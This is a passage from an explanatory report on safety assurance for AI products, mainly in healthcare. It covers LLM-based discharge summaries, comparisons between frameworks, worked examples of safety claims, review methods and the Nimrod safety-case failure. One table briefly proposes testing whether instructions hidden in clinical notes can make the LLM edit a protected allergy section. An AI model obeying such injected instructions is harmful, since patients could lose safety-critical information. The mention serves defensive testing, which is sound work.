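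Participants were comfortable with an assistant that gave general advice on diet and exercise, but much less comfortable with one that explained a patient's own blood results. They discussed the difference between saying that a patient's iron is low and saying that the patient is iron deficient, and thought that suggesting supplements would make even a simple output more medical. They also doubted that a disclaimer would help if the product encouraged people to ask medical questions.

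The workshop did not find an exact boundary, and opinions about hypothetical products are weak evidence of how a real one behaves. Numan's example still shows why a supplier should test features together. An assistant that remembers conversations and has access to blood results may start to monitor a disease, even if neither feature alone would lead it to do so.

#### Safe Summarisation

NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool drafts summaries of hospital stays. An LLM first copies relevant quotations from the clinical notes, then turns them into a summary, which a clinician can accept, edit or rewrite. The team tested the tool on synthetic notes to find out whether they could detect the effects of changing it.

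In the first test, the team replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The summaries became more complete and concise but less readable, apparently because the newer model packed in more information. The team's written criteria did not allow any score to become significantly worse, so the replacement failed on readability. A small prompt change, telling the model that it was a senior consultant, also made its summaries more complete.

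The next test added an unfamiliar disease halfway through the monitoring period. The scores did not change, partly because the LLM could work out what to write from the symptoms and other details. Completeness fell only after the team removed those details from the notes. The team concluded that watching for unusual inputs and getting quick feedback from users would detect such changes better than the automatic scores.

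Those scores came from Claude 3.7 acting as a judge, and in the first test it was also one of the two models being scored. Nobody had calibrated the judge against clinicians. The completeness score varied widely when the team processed the same notes 500 times, and the team decided it needed a better measure. The team did not assess how serious the errors were. The study therefore shows that a supplier can detect some changes in an LLM's output, but not that it can tell whether a new model is safe.

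### What a wrapper can contain

#### Limits on the model's role

A supplier can avoid some hazards by giving a task to ordinary software instead of the model. Numan's list of possible safeguards includes sorting weight changes into gain, loss or no change before the LLM sees them, so that it has fewer chances to draw a wrong conclusion. The list also includes preventing the assistant from storing disease names in its memory. Zheng and colleagues would let foundation models in vehicles and drones help interpret a scene or suggest a plan, but not control the machine directly.

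When ordinary code enforces these limits, they support strong claims. An instruction in the prompt, such as "do not diagnose", provides much weaker support because the model may not follow it. The main drawback of limits is that they can remove the reason for buying the product.

#### Independent checks

Zheng and colleagues recommend checking a model's output independently wherever someone can state precisely what a correct output is. For example, if an assistant tells a factory engineer how tightly to fasten a bolt, a short program can compare the figure and its units with the manufacturer's table. But if the assistant has identified the wrong bolt, its answer may match the table's entry for that bolt and still be dangerous. The assistant should therefore report which part it identified, where the figure came from and when it is unsure.

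Safe Summarisation uses ordinary text matching to check its quotations against the notes. This can detect an invented quotation but not a missing one. A second LLM can check more complicated output, but it may miss the same kinds of errors as the first, and the MHRA concluded that LLM judges are not sufficient on their own.

#### Tests of the whole task

Tests with clinicians or operators can show how people use the model's output, including whether they notice mistakes. Participants should work at normal speed, with the interruptions they would have on a ward or factory floor. Even then, a short study will contain few rare errors, and people may check less carefully after several months of using the system.

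NHS England proposes monitoring how much clinicians edit each summary, but this is an especially poor way to detect omissions, because a clinician who does not know about an allergy has no reason to add it.

#### Version pinning and contracts

Version pinning means continuing to use one named version of a model, so that evidence from earlier tests still applies. It also preserves that version's faults, and it works only until the provider withdraws the version. The provider might change a safety filter around the model without changing the version's name. The supplier should therefore rerun a fixed set of test cases regularly, even when the provider hasn't announced a change.

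A contract can reduce these problems. The supplier could ask for:

- several months' notice before a version changes or disappears;
- a period when both the old and new versions are available;
- prompt warnings about newly discovered faults;
- the provider's test results, with permission to show them to an auditor.

A small supplier may have too little bargaining power to get all of this. The EU AI Act helps somewhat by requiring most providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on their models. But a provider's general tests can't show that a model handles one hospital's abbreviations. NHS England's team likewise notes that two models can get similar benchmark scores and still behave differently on a particular task.

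A predetermined change control plan could cover a move to a new model, as Safe Summarisation's plan does. But the UK's draft rules on such plans exclude Class I devices. TORTUS is a Class I device, and NHS England intends to put Safe Summarisation in the same class. Their developers can still follow a plan, but under those rules no regulator or Approved Body would agree to it in advance.

### Safety case templates for general-purpose AI

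Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and used them to develop templates for AI safety cases. At most about a tenth of the studies linked their safety claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment. The templates therefore require the writer of a safety case to state which changes would make new evidence necessary. The writer must also define any threshold or comparison and explain what makes the evidence good enough.

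A supplier without access to the model can support some of the templates' claims much better than others.

| Type of claim | Example for a summary tool | Can an outside supplier support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited by outside controls | The LLM cannot change the prescription record | Yes, by inspecting and testing its own software |
| Limited to certain conditions | The tool is safe for adult patients on general wards | Yes, with tests under those conditions and controls that keep the tool within them |
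| Compared with something else | The tool omits no more allergies than doctors do now | Yes, if someone measures the doctors' omissions fairly |
| Limited by the model's own nature | The LLM is incapable of giving treatment advice | Hardly, because tests can show only that it did not do so when asked |

One of Lee and colleagues' example arguments is that a new LLM is safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as earlier versions that people used without trouble for over a year. This argument is weak because the new model could still make a mistake that the benchmarks do not cover. A supplier using this template should replace the general benchmarks with tests for the hazards of its own product.

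### A worked example: an omitted drug allergy

The hazard is a discharge summary that omits a known drug allergy. Suppose a patient has a severe reaction to penicillin in hospital. A nurse describes it in the notes, but nobody updates the allergy field in the patient's record. The discharge-summary tool leaves out the reaction, the patient's GP later prescribes a similar antibiotic, and the patient has another reaction.

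Safe Summarisation includes a promising check for omissions. Clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary should answer, including one about allergies. An LLM answers each question from the notes and again from the summary, and a program compares the two answers. A missing answer scores zero, but if the other 48 answers match perfectly, the average score is still 0.98, far above the 0.7 that the developers treat as strong agreement. An omitted allergy should therefore be enough to fail a summary, whatever its average score. The check can also miss the omission if the LLM overlooks the nurse's allergy entry when answering from the notes, because the two answers will then match.

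In a safer design, ordinary code rather than the LLM copies allergies from the allergy field into a protected section of the summary. The LLM searches the notes for any others and shows them to the doctor, who must confirm the final list. The supplier could then make these claims without access to the model.

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| A: Every allergy in the allergy field appears in the summary | Code review, and tests that include long lists and a lost connection to the record | A later change to the record system |
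| B: The LLM cannot edit or delete the protected section | Inspection of its permissions, and attempts to make it do so with instructions hidden in the notes | A new feature that rewrites the whole summary |
| C: The search misses fewer than one in 100 allergies that appear only in the notes | 300 independent, representative cases with no misses | A new model, prompt, ward or style of note |
| D: Doctors catch at least 80% of the allergies that the search misses | A realistic trial in which they catch, for example, 90 of 100 | Doctors checking less carefully over time |
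| E: No new model version goes live before the supplier repeats the tests for C | Version records, and a rehearsal in which the version changes without warning | A change by the provider that keeps the same version name |

Claims A and B are the strongest because the supplier controls the software they describe. But they do not help the patient in this example, who depends on claims C and D because the allergy was never in the field.

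The evidence for C is difficult to collect. If one discharge in 200 involves an allergy that appears only in the notes, the supplier must search about 60,000 discharges to find 300 cases. It could instead add invented allergies to other patients' notes, but these may be easier for the system to detect than real ones. Clinicians who reviewed NHS England's synthetic notes found them too wordy, with some unrealistic abbreviations. It would be sensible for the supplier to use both real and invented cases and report the results for the real ones separately.

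A hospital with 50,000 discharges a year would have about 250 such allergies. If the search misses 1% of them and doctors catch 80% of those, one omission reaches a GP about every two years. This assumes that doctors do as well with the allergies the LLM misses as they did in the trial. An allergy in a long nursing note could be hard for both the LLM and doctors to find. If doctors caught none of the missed allergies, five omissions would reach a GP every two years.

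The hospital still has to decide whether that is acceptable. It could compare the tool with current practice by asking reviewers to look for omitted allergies in summaries written with and without the tool, but not telling them which are which. If doctors working without the tool omit ten such allergies a year, the tool would probably be an improvement even in the worse case.

When the provider withdraws the tested model, C no longer has supporting evidence, and D may need checking too because the new model could miss different allergies. A and B still hold. The hospital could turn off the search and keep the protected section, but doctors would have to go back to searching the notes for allergies themselves until the supplier had tested the replacement.

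## Where the requirements overlap and where they diverge

A company that has assured a product under one framework may need to meet another for its next customer or regulator. The table compares the requirements. "Road standards" means ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600. The aircraft column is based on DO-178C, with notes where EASA's guidance adds something for machine learning. The BS 30440 column follows the public overview by Sujan and colleagues.

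| | AMLAS | US defence framework | BS 30440 | Medical device rules | Road standards | Aircraft standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is assured | ML component | AI-enabled system | Healthcare AI product | Device, for its intended purpose | Vehicle, its electronics and its AI elements | Airborne software; EASA adds the trained model |
| Top-level claim | Component meets its safety requirements | System achieves its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk | Product conforms to every clause | Device is safe and effective, or meets the legal requirements | Vehicle is acceptably safe (UL 4600) | Software meets the objectives for its level |
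| Compulsory written argument | Yes | Yes | No, but evidence for each clause | No safety case in general, but technical documents | Yes, under ISO 26262 and UL 4600 | No safety case, but plans and records |
| Who sets thresholds | Developer, from the system's hazards | Developer and stakeholders | Not in the overview | Manufacturer, subject to review | Mostly the developer | Authority sets failure rates for the most serious effects |
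| Data requirements | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Documented, with methods left open | Evidence of whom the supplier tested it on | Representative, with separate test data | In ISO/PAS 8800 | None for training data in DO-178C; EASA adds them |
| Independent checking | Verification data kept from developers | Reviewers named in the plan | Outside auditor | Regulator or independent body, except for most low-risk devices | Independent assessor (UL 4600) | Certification authority |
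| Human factors | Where they affect safety | Users, interactions and training | In all five phases | Users, workflow and labels | Driver's control and foreseeable misuse | Human oversight, by EASA's AI level |
| Proof of benefit | No | Yes, for the mission | Yes, for patients | Depends on the class and route | No | No |
| Fairness | Where it affects safety | Through ethical principles | Yes | Results by subgroup (FDA draft) | Where it affects safety | Not in DO-178C |
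| Security | Where it affects safety | Yes, including attacks on the model | Not in the overview | Yes | Mostly in separate standards | In separate standards |
| Environmental impact | No | If it counts as a harm | Yes, carbon | No carbon criterion | No | Not in DO-178C |
| Monitoring | At run time and in periodic reviews | Ten maintenance activities | One of the five phases | Duties after sale, including incident reports | In ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Through airworthiness rules |
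| Who accepts | Whoever decides on deployment | Stakeholders named in the plan | Auditor, then the buyer | Regulator, independent body or, for low-risk devices, the manufacturer | Depends on the country's vehicle law | EASA, the FAA or another authority |
| Legal force | None | None | None, unless a contract requires it | Law | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires them | Accepted way to comply with the law |

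### The shared core

Six requirements recur in almost every column, and a company can keep one set of records for each of them.

| Shared requirement | Record to keep | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Defined context | One description of the users, setting and limits | For a medical device, the wording also affects the legal class |
| Hazard analysis | One log of hazards, causes and controls | The scales for severity and probability |
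| Suitable data | Sources, labelling methods and known gaps | Which people and places the data must represent |
| Independent testing | Results for each condition, from data the developers never saw | Whether an outside body must check the results |
| Monitoring | Faults, outcomes and the version in use | Who must receive reports, and how soon |
| Change control | A history of versions and the tests repeated for each | Which changes need permission |

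DO-178C is the main exception because it has no requirements for training data, which EASA's learning assurance would add.

The requirements overlap most in the technical work on the model. A record of how experts labelled 4,000 images is equally useful to a safety engineer, an auditor and a regulator. They are more likely to disagree on whether 4,000 is enough and on what else the company has to prove.

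### Benefit as well as safety

Paterson and colleagues distinguish the safety claims in AMLAS from claims about reliability or performance, and the method has no stage for showing that a product is worth using. For example, software that is supposed to move urgent X-rays to the front of a radiologist's queue but always leaves the order unchanged does no direct harm, so it could satisfy a narrow set of safety requirements even though no hospital would want it.

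Healthcare needs such a stage because many treatments and tests do some harm. Doctors accept a drug's side effects only if it helps enough, so ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to weigh the remaining risk against the benefits. A pedestrian, by contrast, bears some of the risk of a self-driving car but gets little benefit from it, so road standards concentrate on limiting the harm and leave buyers to decide whether the car is useful.

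The US defence framework also covers effectiveness, but for a different reason. Kapusta and colleagues include damage to "mission outcomes" in their definition of harm, so a drone that fails to find a missing soldier counts as causing harm even if it lands safely.

The difference between healthcare and other fields is smaller in practice than it appears in the table, because many US medical devices reach the market through comparison with an older product, without a study of whether patients do better.

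### Equity and carbon

A limit on total risk can still leave one group facing far more risk than others, as happened with the road worker in the SMIRK tests. A safety team could prevent this by setting a limit for each group, but AMLAS requires this only if the team identifies the difference as a safety problem.

BS 30440 treats equity as a core criterion, probably because the standard's main buyers would be health services that have to serve everyone. Sujan and colleagues extend equity to who takes part in development and decision-making. Test results cannot provide evidence of participation, so the supplier needs records of whom it consulted and what it changed as a result.

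The panel behind BS 30440 added carbon criteria because it expected AI to spread through healthcare and use much more energy. According to Sujan and colleagues, the response in the public consultation was "overwhelmingly positive". AMLAS deliberately leaves out the energy a model uses unless it affects safety, as it might in a drone whose battery could run out. Cars and aircraft already have to meet separate emissions rules, so there was less reason to add any to their software standards.

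These criteria can conflict with safety. Running three models and comparing their answers might catch more errors, but it would use about three times as much electricity. BS 30440 covers both effects in one assessment. A team using only AMLAS could choose to run three models without calculating the extra electricity use.

### Arguments and audits

AMLAS requires an explicit argument because engineers have few established practices for machine learning. Hawkins and colleagues use a common definition under which a safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a case is compelling. An auditor needs clauses that can be applied consistently to many products. A hospital without safety engineers can then use the resulting certificate when it chooses a supplier.

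Each approach can miss something that the other would catch. Suppose one clause requires tests on suitable patients and another requires tests with clinicians. A supplier might meet the first with version 1 of its model and the second with version 2. Unless another clause requires the same version for both, the product could pass even though neither version went through both tests. A safety argument should expose this gap, because its author has to explain how the two results support the same claim.

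However, someone writing an argument may overlook a subject that a list of clauses would have included. A supplier with enough time should use the clauses to look for missing subjects and the argument to check that the evidence fits together.

### People, attackers and numbers

Human factors requirements differ partly because users have different amounts of training. Airlines train pilots on each type of aircraft, while people can drive an unfamiliar car without any training on it. Hospital staff are somewhere in between, and many first use a tool during a busy shift. A warning that works for a trained pilot might need new tests before hospitals use the same design.

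Security is central to the defence framework because enemies have strong reasons to attack the system. For road vehicles and aircraft, safety and security developed as separate fields, each with its own standards.

Aviation authorities can set maximum failure rates centrally because they have long experience of what happens when particular aircraft functions fail. A single maximum would make little sense for all healthcare AI, because missing a collapsed lung can kill a patient within hours, while an error in scheduling clinic appointments may only cause a few hours' inconvenience.

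### Words that change meaning

"Validation" causes the most confusion. It has a meaning in the drug industry in addition to its meanings in engineering and machine learning. *Modernizing and designing evaluation frameworks for connected sensor technologies in medicine* explains that drug companies may call a product "validated" if it complies with good-practice rules for trials, factories or laboratories.

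Even a more precise term can mislead. The Digital Medicine Society's V3+ framework, for sensors and similar technology, divides the work into verification and three kinds of validation. *Quality of Evidence in Remote Monitoring of Patients With Liver Cirrhosis* describes them as follows:

- usability validation tests whether people can use the technology easily and efficiently;
- analytical validation tests whether it measures, detects or predicts accurately;
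- clinical validation tests whether using it brings meaningful clinical benefits.

Under IMDRF's definition, clinical validation only has to show that a tool's output is clinically meaningful. A tool that correctly identifies collapsed lungs could pass that test but fail one that requires a benefit to patients, because they might not be treated any sooner.

"Risk" usually, but not always, combines the severity of harm with its probability. Kapusta and colleagues point out that cybersecurity specialists often assess it through vulnerability scans, threat models and attempted break-ins. In the EU AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal category that a product can fall into however rarely it fails. The integrity levels in ISO 26262 depend on severity, exposure and controllability, not on how likely the component is to fail. A company should not copy a "medium" rating from one document to another without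 recalculating it.

"Monitoring" can mean using software to check a car's camera several times a second, or having staff collect complaints and report serious incidents to a regulator. A nurse may take it to mean watching a patient. A hospital whose contract promises "continuous monitoring" should find out what the supplier will observe and who has to act on the findings.

### A chest X-ray tool with an AMLAS safety case

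Suppose a British company has software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspicious ones to the front of the queue. Radiologists still read every X-ray. The company has completed an AMLAS safety case and now wants BS 30440 certification for NHS customers and FDA authorisation for the US, probably through a 510(k). It would also need to meet British device law and DCB0129, but much of the evidence would be the same.

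| Evidence | Status | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the operating context | Reusable | Use the same limits in the intended purpose |
| Method for establishing the correct answers | Reusable | Include how often the experts disagreed |
| Log of development decisions | Reusable | Mark the version it wants to sell |
| Proof that developers never saw the verification data | Reusable | Add the access records |
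| Integration tests | Reusable | Check that US hospitals will use the same hardware |
| Verification results | Reusable after rework | Report them by type of case, patient group, site and scanner |
| Hazard analysis | Reusable after rework | Extend it to the whole device and add the ISO 14971 steps |
| Safety argument | Reusable after rework | Link each item of evidence to the BS 30440 clauses |
| Monitoring plan | Reusable after rework | Add complaints, incident reports and deadlines |
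| Tests on US patients | Missing | Collect X-rays from several US hospitals |
| Effect on waiting times | Missing | Measure them with and without the tool |
| Radiologists' use of the tool | Missing | Observe them during normal shifts |
| Carbon impact | Missing | Measure the electricity for training and for each X-ray |
| Security tests, labels and other device records | Missing | Prepare them for the submission |
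| Early evidence of need and users' involvement | Missing | Look for dated records from the start of the project |

The last item could prevent certification, because the company cannot create this evidence afterwards, though it can still create most of the device documents. *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs* recommends following ISO 13485 for quality management and IEC 62304 for the life cycle of medical software, and a company that has followed neither will have a lot of work to do.

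#### Reworking the test results

The verification results need rework partly because AMLAS encourages testers to add hard cases. Suppose the company tested its system on 400 X-rays that showed a collapsed lung, and half were hard because the collapse was very small or medical tubes were in the way.

| Type of case | X-rays | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 200 | 176 | 88% |
| Ordinary | 200 | 196 | 98% |
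| All | 400 | 372 | 93% |

If only one case in five is hard in normal practice, the same correction as for the stop-sign detector gives an expected sensitivity of 96%. The company should also report the 88%, for hospitals whose patients often have chest tubes.

Some patient groups may have too few cases to estimate the tool's sensitivity precisely. For example, if the tool found 22 of 24 collapsed lungs among Asian patients, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 73% to 99%.

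The company also has good reason to test at new hospitals before it applies. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* reports that many published performance claims for ultrasound AI come from stored data at a single centre, with no external test, and that the gap between published and deployed performance remains large. X-ray software may differ, but a regulator will not want to assume that it does.

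#### Measuring the benefit

The benefit depends on the queue as well as the model. Suppose 100 X-rays are waiting, two of them show a collapsed lung, and a radiologist spends three minutes on each. The last patient in the queue waits about five hours. If the tool finds 96% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 5% of the other X-rays, it will move about seven X-rays to the front, and the radiologist will reach all of them within about 21 minutes.

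If the tool misses a collapsed lung, the patient could wait up to 21 minutes longer than before, because flagged X-rays move ahead in the queue. The company should add this delay to the hazard log. At another hospital with only four X-rays in its queue, the tool can save at most a few minutes, which may not justify even a small risk.

One study could supply several of the missing items. The hospitals might use the tool's queue order in randomly chosen weeks and their usual order in the others, and record when a radiologist opened each X-ray. With one collapsed lung in every 50 X-rays, 15,000 X-rays would contain about 300 cases. If the tool's sensitivity is 96%, 300 cases would be enough to estimate it to within about two percentage points. The study could also cover patient groups and scanners, though small groups would need more cases. Researchers could also check whether radiologists read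 the X-rays at the back of the queue less carefully.

If the company publishes the results, reporting checklists can help it avoid leaving out details. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging* recommends CLAIM for imaging studies, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and CONSORT-AI for reports of randomised trials.

#### An NHS trust's comparison of two tools

BSI's *How BS 30440 is powering safer smarter NHS innovation* describes how Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust used the standard to compare two tools that find fractures on X-rays. The trust tested the tools on stored X-rays, then ran them silently on current patients. It also prepared a clinical safety report and an ethical assessment, scored the tools with a points system and surveyed staff. Although auditors can certify products against the standard, this example shows that hospitals can also use it to choose a product, even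 where no certified product is available.

The better tool found 93% of fractures and correctly cleared 98.8% of the other X-rays, with an overall accuracy of 97%. These figures imply that about three in ten X-rays in the test showed a fracture. At that rate, about 97% of the tool's positive results would be correct, but this would fall to about 90% if only one X-ray in ten showed a fracture. A hospital with different patients should therefore recalculate the results before copying the trust's decision.

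BSI publishes the standard and has an interest in promoting it. Its summary omits the number of X-rays and the other tool's results, so readers cannot judge how much better the winning tool performed.

### What published comparisons have found

#### A voluntary guide and a government guideline

Vigeant and colleagues compared the responsible AI guide from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of medical centres, companies and federal agencies, with the Trustworthy AI guideline from South Korea's science ministry. The Korean guideline is separate from the health research guideline described in *Developing a Framework for Self-regulatory Governance in Healthcare AI Research*.

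The researchers drew five dimensions from concepts that appeared in more than half of several international frameworks, including NIST's. After a pilot they added two more, operational maturity and public accessibility. Four evaluators in the US and three in South Korea then scored both documents from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive). They discussed their differences and agreed on a final score for each dimension.

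| Dimension | CHAI guide | Korean guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Core principles | 4 | 5 |
| Coverage of the AI life cycle | 4 | 5 |
| Design and tools | 4 | 3 |
| Governance | 3 | 5 |
| Range of stakeholders | 4 | 4 |
| Operational maturity | 2 | 4 |
| Public accessibility | 5 | 3 |

The Korean guideline scored higher on governance largely because a government body has clear authority over it. CHAI offers more practical tools and makes all of them public. Its guide scored low on maturity because it was still a draft and was little used in US health systems.

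The scores depend on how the evaluators read the documents. For example, two evaluators gave the Korean guideline's core principles a 3, the other five gave a 5, and the group settled on 5. Vigeant and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 for CHAI and 0.47 for the Korean guideline, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Applying the usual formula to the individual scores they publish gives lower values, about 0.49 and 0.43. The broad contrast between the two documents is probably reliable, but a one-point difference may not be.

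The study did not test whether either document makes AI safer. Its most useful result for a supplier is a list of matching parts. CHAI's model card, a short summary of what a model does and how well, contains four sections that correspond to parts of Korea's ethics impact assessment:

| CHAI model card | Korean assessment |
|---|---|
| Intended clinical use | Purpose |
| Description of the training data | Risks and bias |
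| Results for subgroups | Fairness |
| Monitoring plan | Management after deployment |

A company could reuse most of the text, but it would have to check each section for extra questions. A description of training data, for instance, does not by itself identify the risks the data create.

#### Nineteen frameworks for health systems

*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 frameworks that help health systems govern AI. The team found them by searching eight academic databases, which returned 10,175 records, and other sources. Two reviewers rated each framework's quality with an adapted version of a tool for assessing health system guidance.

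| Process | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Validation or evaluation | 18 (95%) |
| Data governance | 17 (89%) |
| Risk assessment and management | 17 (89%) |
| Maintenance and monitoring | 16 (84%) |
| Identifying the need or problem | 14 (74%) |
| Integration into clinical work | 9 (47%) |

This is fairly strong evidence of a shared core in healthcare, but the same process name can mean different things in two frameworks. Of the 19 frameworks, 14 dealt with data security and only six with data quality. A hospital could closely follow a framework that doesn't cover data quality and still buy a model trained on badly labelled scans. Seventeen included ethical principles, but only four treated equity as an outcome to measure. Fourteen called for developers to identify a need first, but none provided a tool for doing so. Alami and colleagues also recommend adding environmental indicators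 to future evaluation and monitoring.

The frameworks were weakest on practical advice. On a seven-point scale, 17 of the 19 scored 3 or less for how well they dealt with implementation, including costs and barriers. The review classed seven frameworks as high quality, but only relative to the others. It divided the 19 into three groups by overall score, and 53% was enough for the top group, so the frameworks in it are not necessarily good.

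Neither BS 30440 nor AMLAS is among the 19 documents in the review, which included only those whose authors described them as AI governance for health systems. A hospital that searched only for documents described this way could miss the most detailed methods for testing a product. *AI Quality Standards in Health Care* takes a wider view and maps standards to phases of a product's life. This is a good way to find documents, but it does not establish that two of them have the same requirements.

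### One framework or several

The best argument for a single framework is that having many duplicates work and leaves gaps. Kapusta and colleagues describe defence developers who have to rerun tests or write slightly different reports for separate offices, while dangers that span offices go unnoticed. Sujan and colleagues found guidance on healthcare AI scattered over hundreds of documents, which the panel for BS 30440 tried to bring together.

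New frameworks are still appearing. After interviewing 14 staff in a single intensive care unit, Barry and colleagues proposed one called TACT because they thought existing frameworks did not adequately address whether clinical teams trust and adopt AI. They may be right about the gap, but suppliers now have one more framework to compare.

There is also some evidence of common principles. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* combines ideas from human, software and AI assurance into 20 precepts meant to apply across fields. Practitioners who reviewed them in a workshop identified gaps in data governance, explainability and how people work with autonomous systems. Agreement on how many test cases a regulator should accept would save developers more work, but it is much harder to reach than agreement on precepts.

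Supporters of separate frameworks can point out that assurance depends on institutions as well as documents. South Korea's guideline for health researchers extends the phases of clinical trials to six stages of AI research, so existing ethics boards and staff can use much of what they already know. *Developing a Framework for Self-regulatory Governance in Healthcare AI Research* acknowledges that the guideline relies on self-regulation and that nobody has yet tested it in practice. Even so, a universal framework would have to replace or duplicate such arrangements in every field.

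A framework that suits everyone tends to leave the hardest decisions open. The US defence framework, for example, leaves open the limits on performance and risk. *Responsible AI practice and AI education are central to AI implementation*, a review for medical imaging staff in Europe, says that a single approach to AI ethics is proving too difficult even within healthcare.

In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues take a position between the two. They argue that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems, but that engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. AMLAS works this way, because teams that use it can keep their own field's rules for the whole product.

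It seems most practical for fields to share methods and records for data, training and model tests, where their needs are similar, and to keep separate rules for benefit, acceptable risk and who gives permission. London's NHS has tried something similar on a smaller scale. According to BSI, London's five regional care systems worked on a common process based on BS 30440, with standard templates for ethics and monitoring and a place for the DCB0160 safety work.

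Sharing evidence also spreads any errors in it. If the chest X-ray company mislabelled some of its images, the mistake would weaken the safety case, the certificate and the FDA submission. Each reviewer might also assume that another had checked the labels. The company should therefore record who examined each shared item and what they checked, so that the three approvals do not all depend on data that nobody outside the company has examined.

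## Reviewing an assurance case and finding its weak points

A reviewer's job is to look for reasons the top claim might be false. This is slow work because authors often assume that readers know the system as well as they do. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), reviewers sometimes have to search through documents to find the argument, and may end up checking the presentation instead of the reasoning. Reviewing the case in a fixed order helps prevent this.

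### A review in six steps

Suppose a hospital is about to buy software that moves X-rays of collapsed lungs to the front of the queue, and asks someone to review the software's assurance case.

1. **Check the context.** Compare the patients, scanners, staff and software version in the case with those at the hospital.
2. **Read the top claim.** Ask what observation would prove it false. If nobody can say, as with "the tool is safe", the claim is too vague to review.
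3. **Test each inference.** Ask, as with the stop-sign detector, whether the claim could be false even if all its supporting claims were true.
4. **Examine each assumption.** Find out who checks that it still holds, and what they will do if it doesn't.
5. **Open the evidence.** Read the original test reports as well as the summaries, and check the version, the sample and who did the testing.
6. **Look for what is absent.** Search for hazards without a claim, tests without results and groups of patients whom nobody tested.

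The last step is the hardest because nothing in the document prompts the reviewer, so a list of prompts from elsewhere is useful. Chen and colleagues divide the development of a self-driving car into requirements, testing and the period after release, and examine each in terms of people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. For the X-ray tool, considering people in the period after release might lead the reviewer to ask who would notice if the software stopped sorting the queue at night.

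Reviewers should write down their doubts before reading how the assurance case answers them, because a confident answer can make a doubt seem smaller than it is. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) mentions an industrial case with about 500 elements. At ten minutes each, a full review would take about 83 hours, so reviewers should start with the claims that would do the most harm if they were wrong.

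### Signs of common failures

| Failure | What it might look like for the X-ray tool | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is wider than the tests | The claim covers all adults, but every test patient was well enough to stand | Results from X-rays of patients in bed |
| Evidence about a process supports a claim about a result | "We followed ISO 14971, so the remaining risk is low" | The estimated risk and the data behind it |
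| Test data leaked into training | The score is much higher than at any new hospital | A search for patients who appear in both datasets |
| A word changes meaning | "Detected" means flagged in one claim and seen by a radiologist in another | One definition, used throughout |
| The argument is circular | Experts saw the tool's output before deciding the correct answers | Labels from experts who did not see it |
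| The evidence is out of date | The tests used version 1 and the hospital will get version 2 | Repeated tests, or a reason why the change does not matter |

Even a small overlap between training and test data can change whether a tool meets its requirement. Suppose 30% of the test X-rays come from patients who also appear in the training data. The tool finds 99% of collapsed lungs in those X-rays and 88% in the others. Its overall score is 91.3%, so it passes a 90% requirement that it would fail on new patients.

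Evidence about a process, including a certificate from a conformity audit, can make a test report more believable but cannot replace it.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

The main objection to assurance cases is that people who set out to prove a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this criticism in a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias may be impossible.

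The best-known example is Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had produced a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the official review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

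Haddon-Cave (2009), the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review*, called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the task became a paperwork exercise. He also found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". A reviewer who knew nothing about aircraft could have discovered this by counting entries in the hazard log.

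Thirty years of flying was also weaker evidence than it seemed. In a 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said that maintenance problems increased as the aircraft aged, and that they were used more heavily from the late 1990s. The record therefore came partly from a time when the aircraft were newer and did less demanding work.

The Nimrod disaster shows that a safety case can reassure people about a dangerous system. It does not show that the aircraft would have been safer without one, since the design flaws had gone unnoticed for decades before anyone wrote the safety case. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) rejects some other criticisms, such as the idea that engineers only ever write a safety case at the end of development, but accepts that confirmation bias is a real danger. That concession carries some weight because all three authors work at York, where much of the method originated.

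### Independent reviewers

One way to handle bias in an assurance case is to accept that its authors will be biased and have someone else argue against it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this to a trial, in which nobody expects the defence lawyer to be neutral because the prosecutor argues the other side. They recommend that the case's authors challenge it first, followed by experts elsewhere in the organisation and then outsiders, with the authors revising it after each round. As an example of what outsiders can find, they cite a review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch.

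The Nimrod had an independent adviser, though, so formal independence is not enough. Leveson is also concerned that regulators may adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence. On the System Safety Mailing List in 2014, Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why, if the bias is such a problem, it does not badly affect the engineers who check civil aircraft designs for the US regulator.

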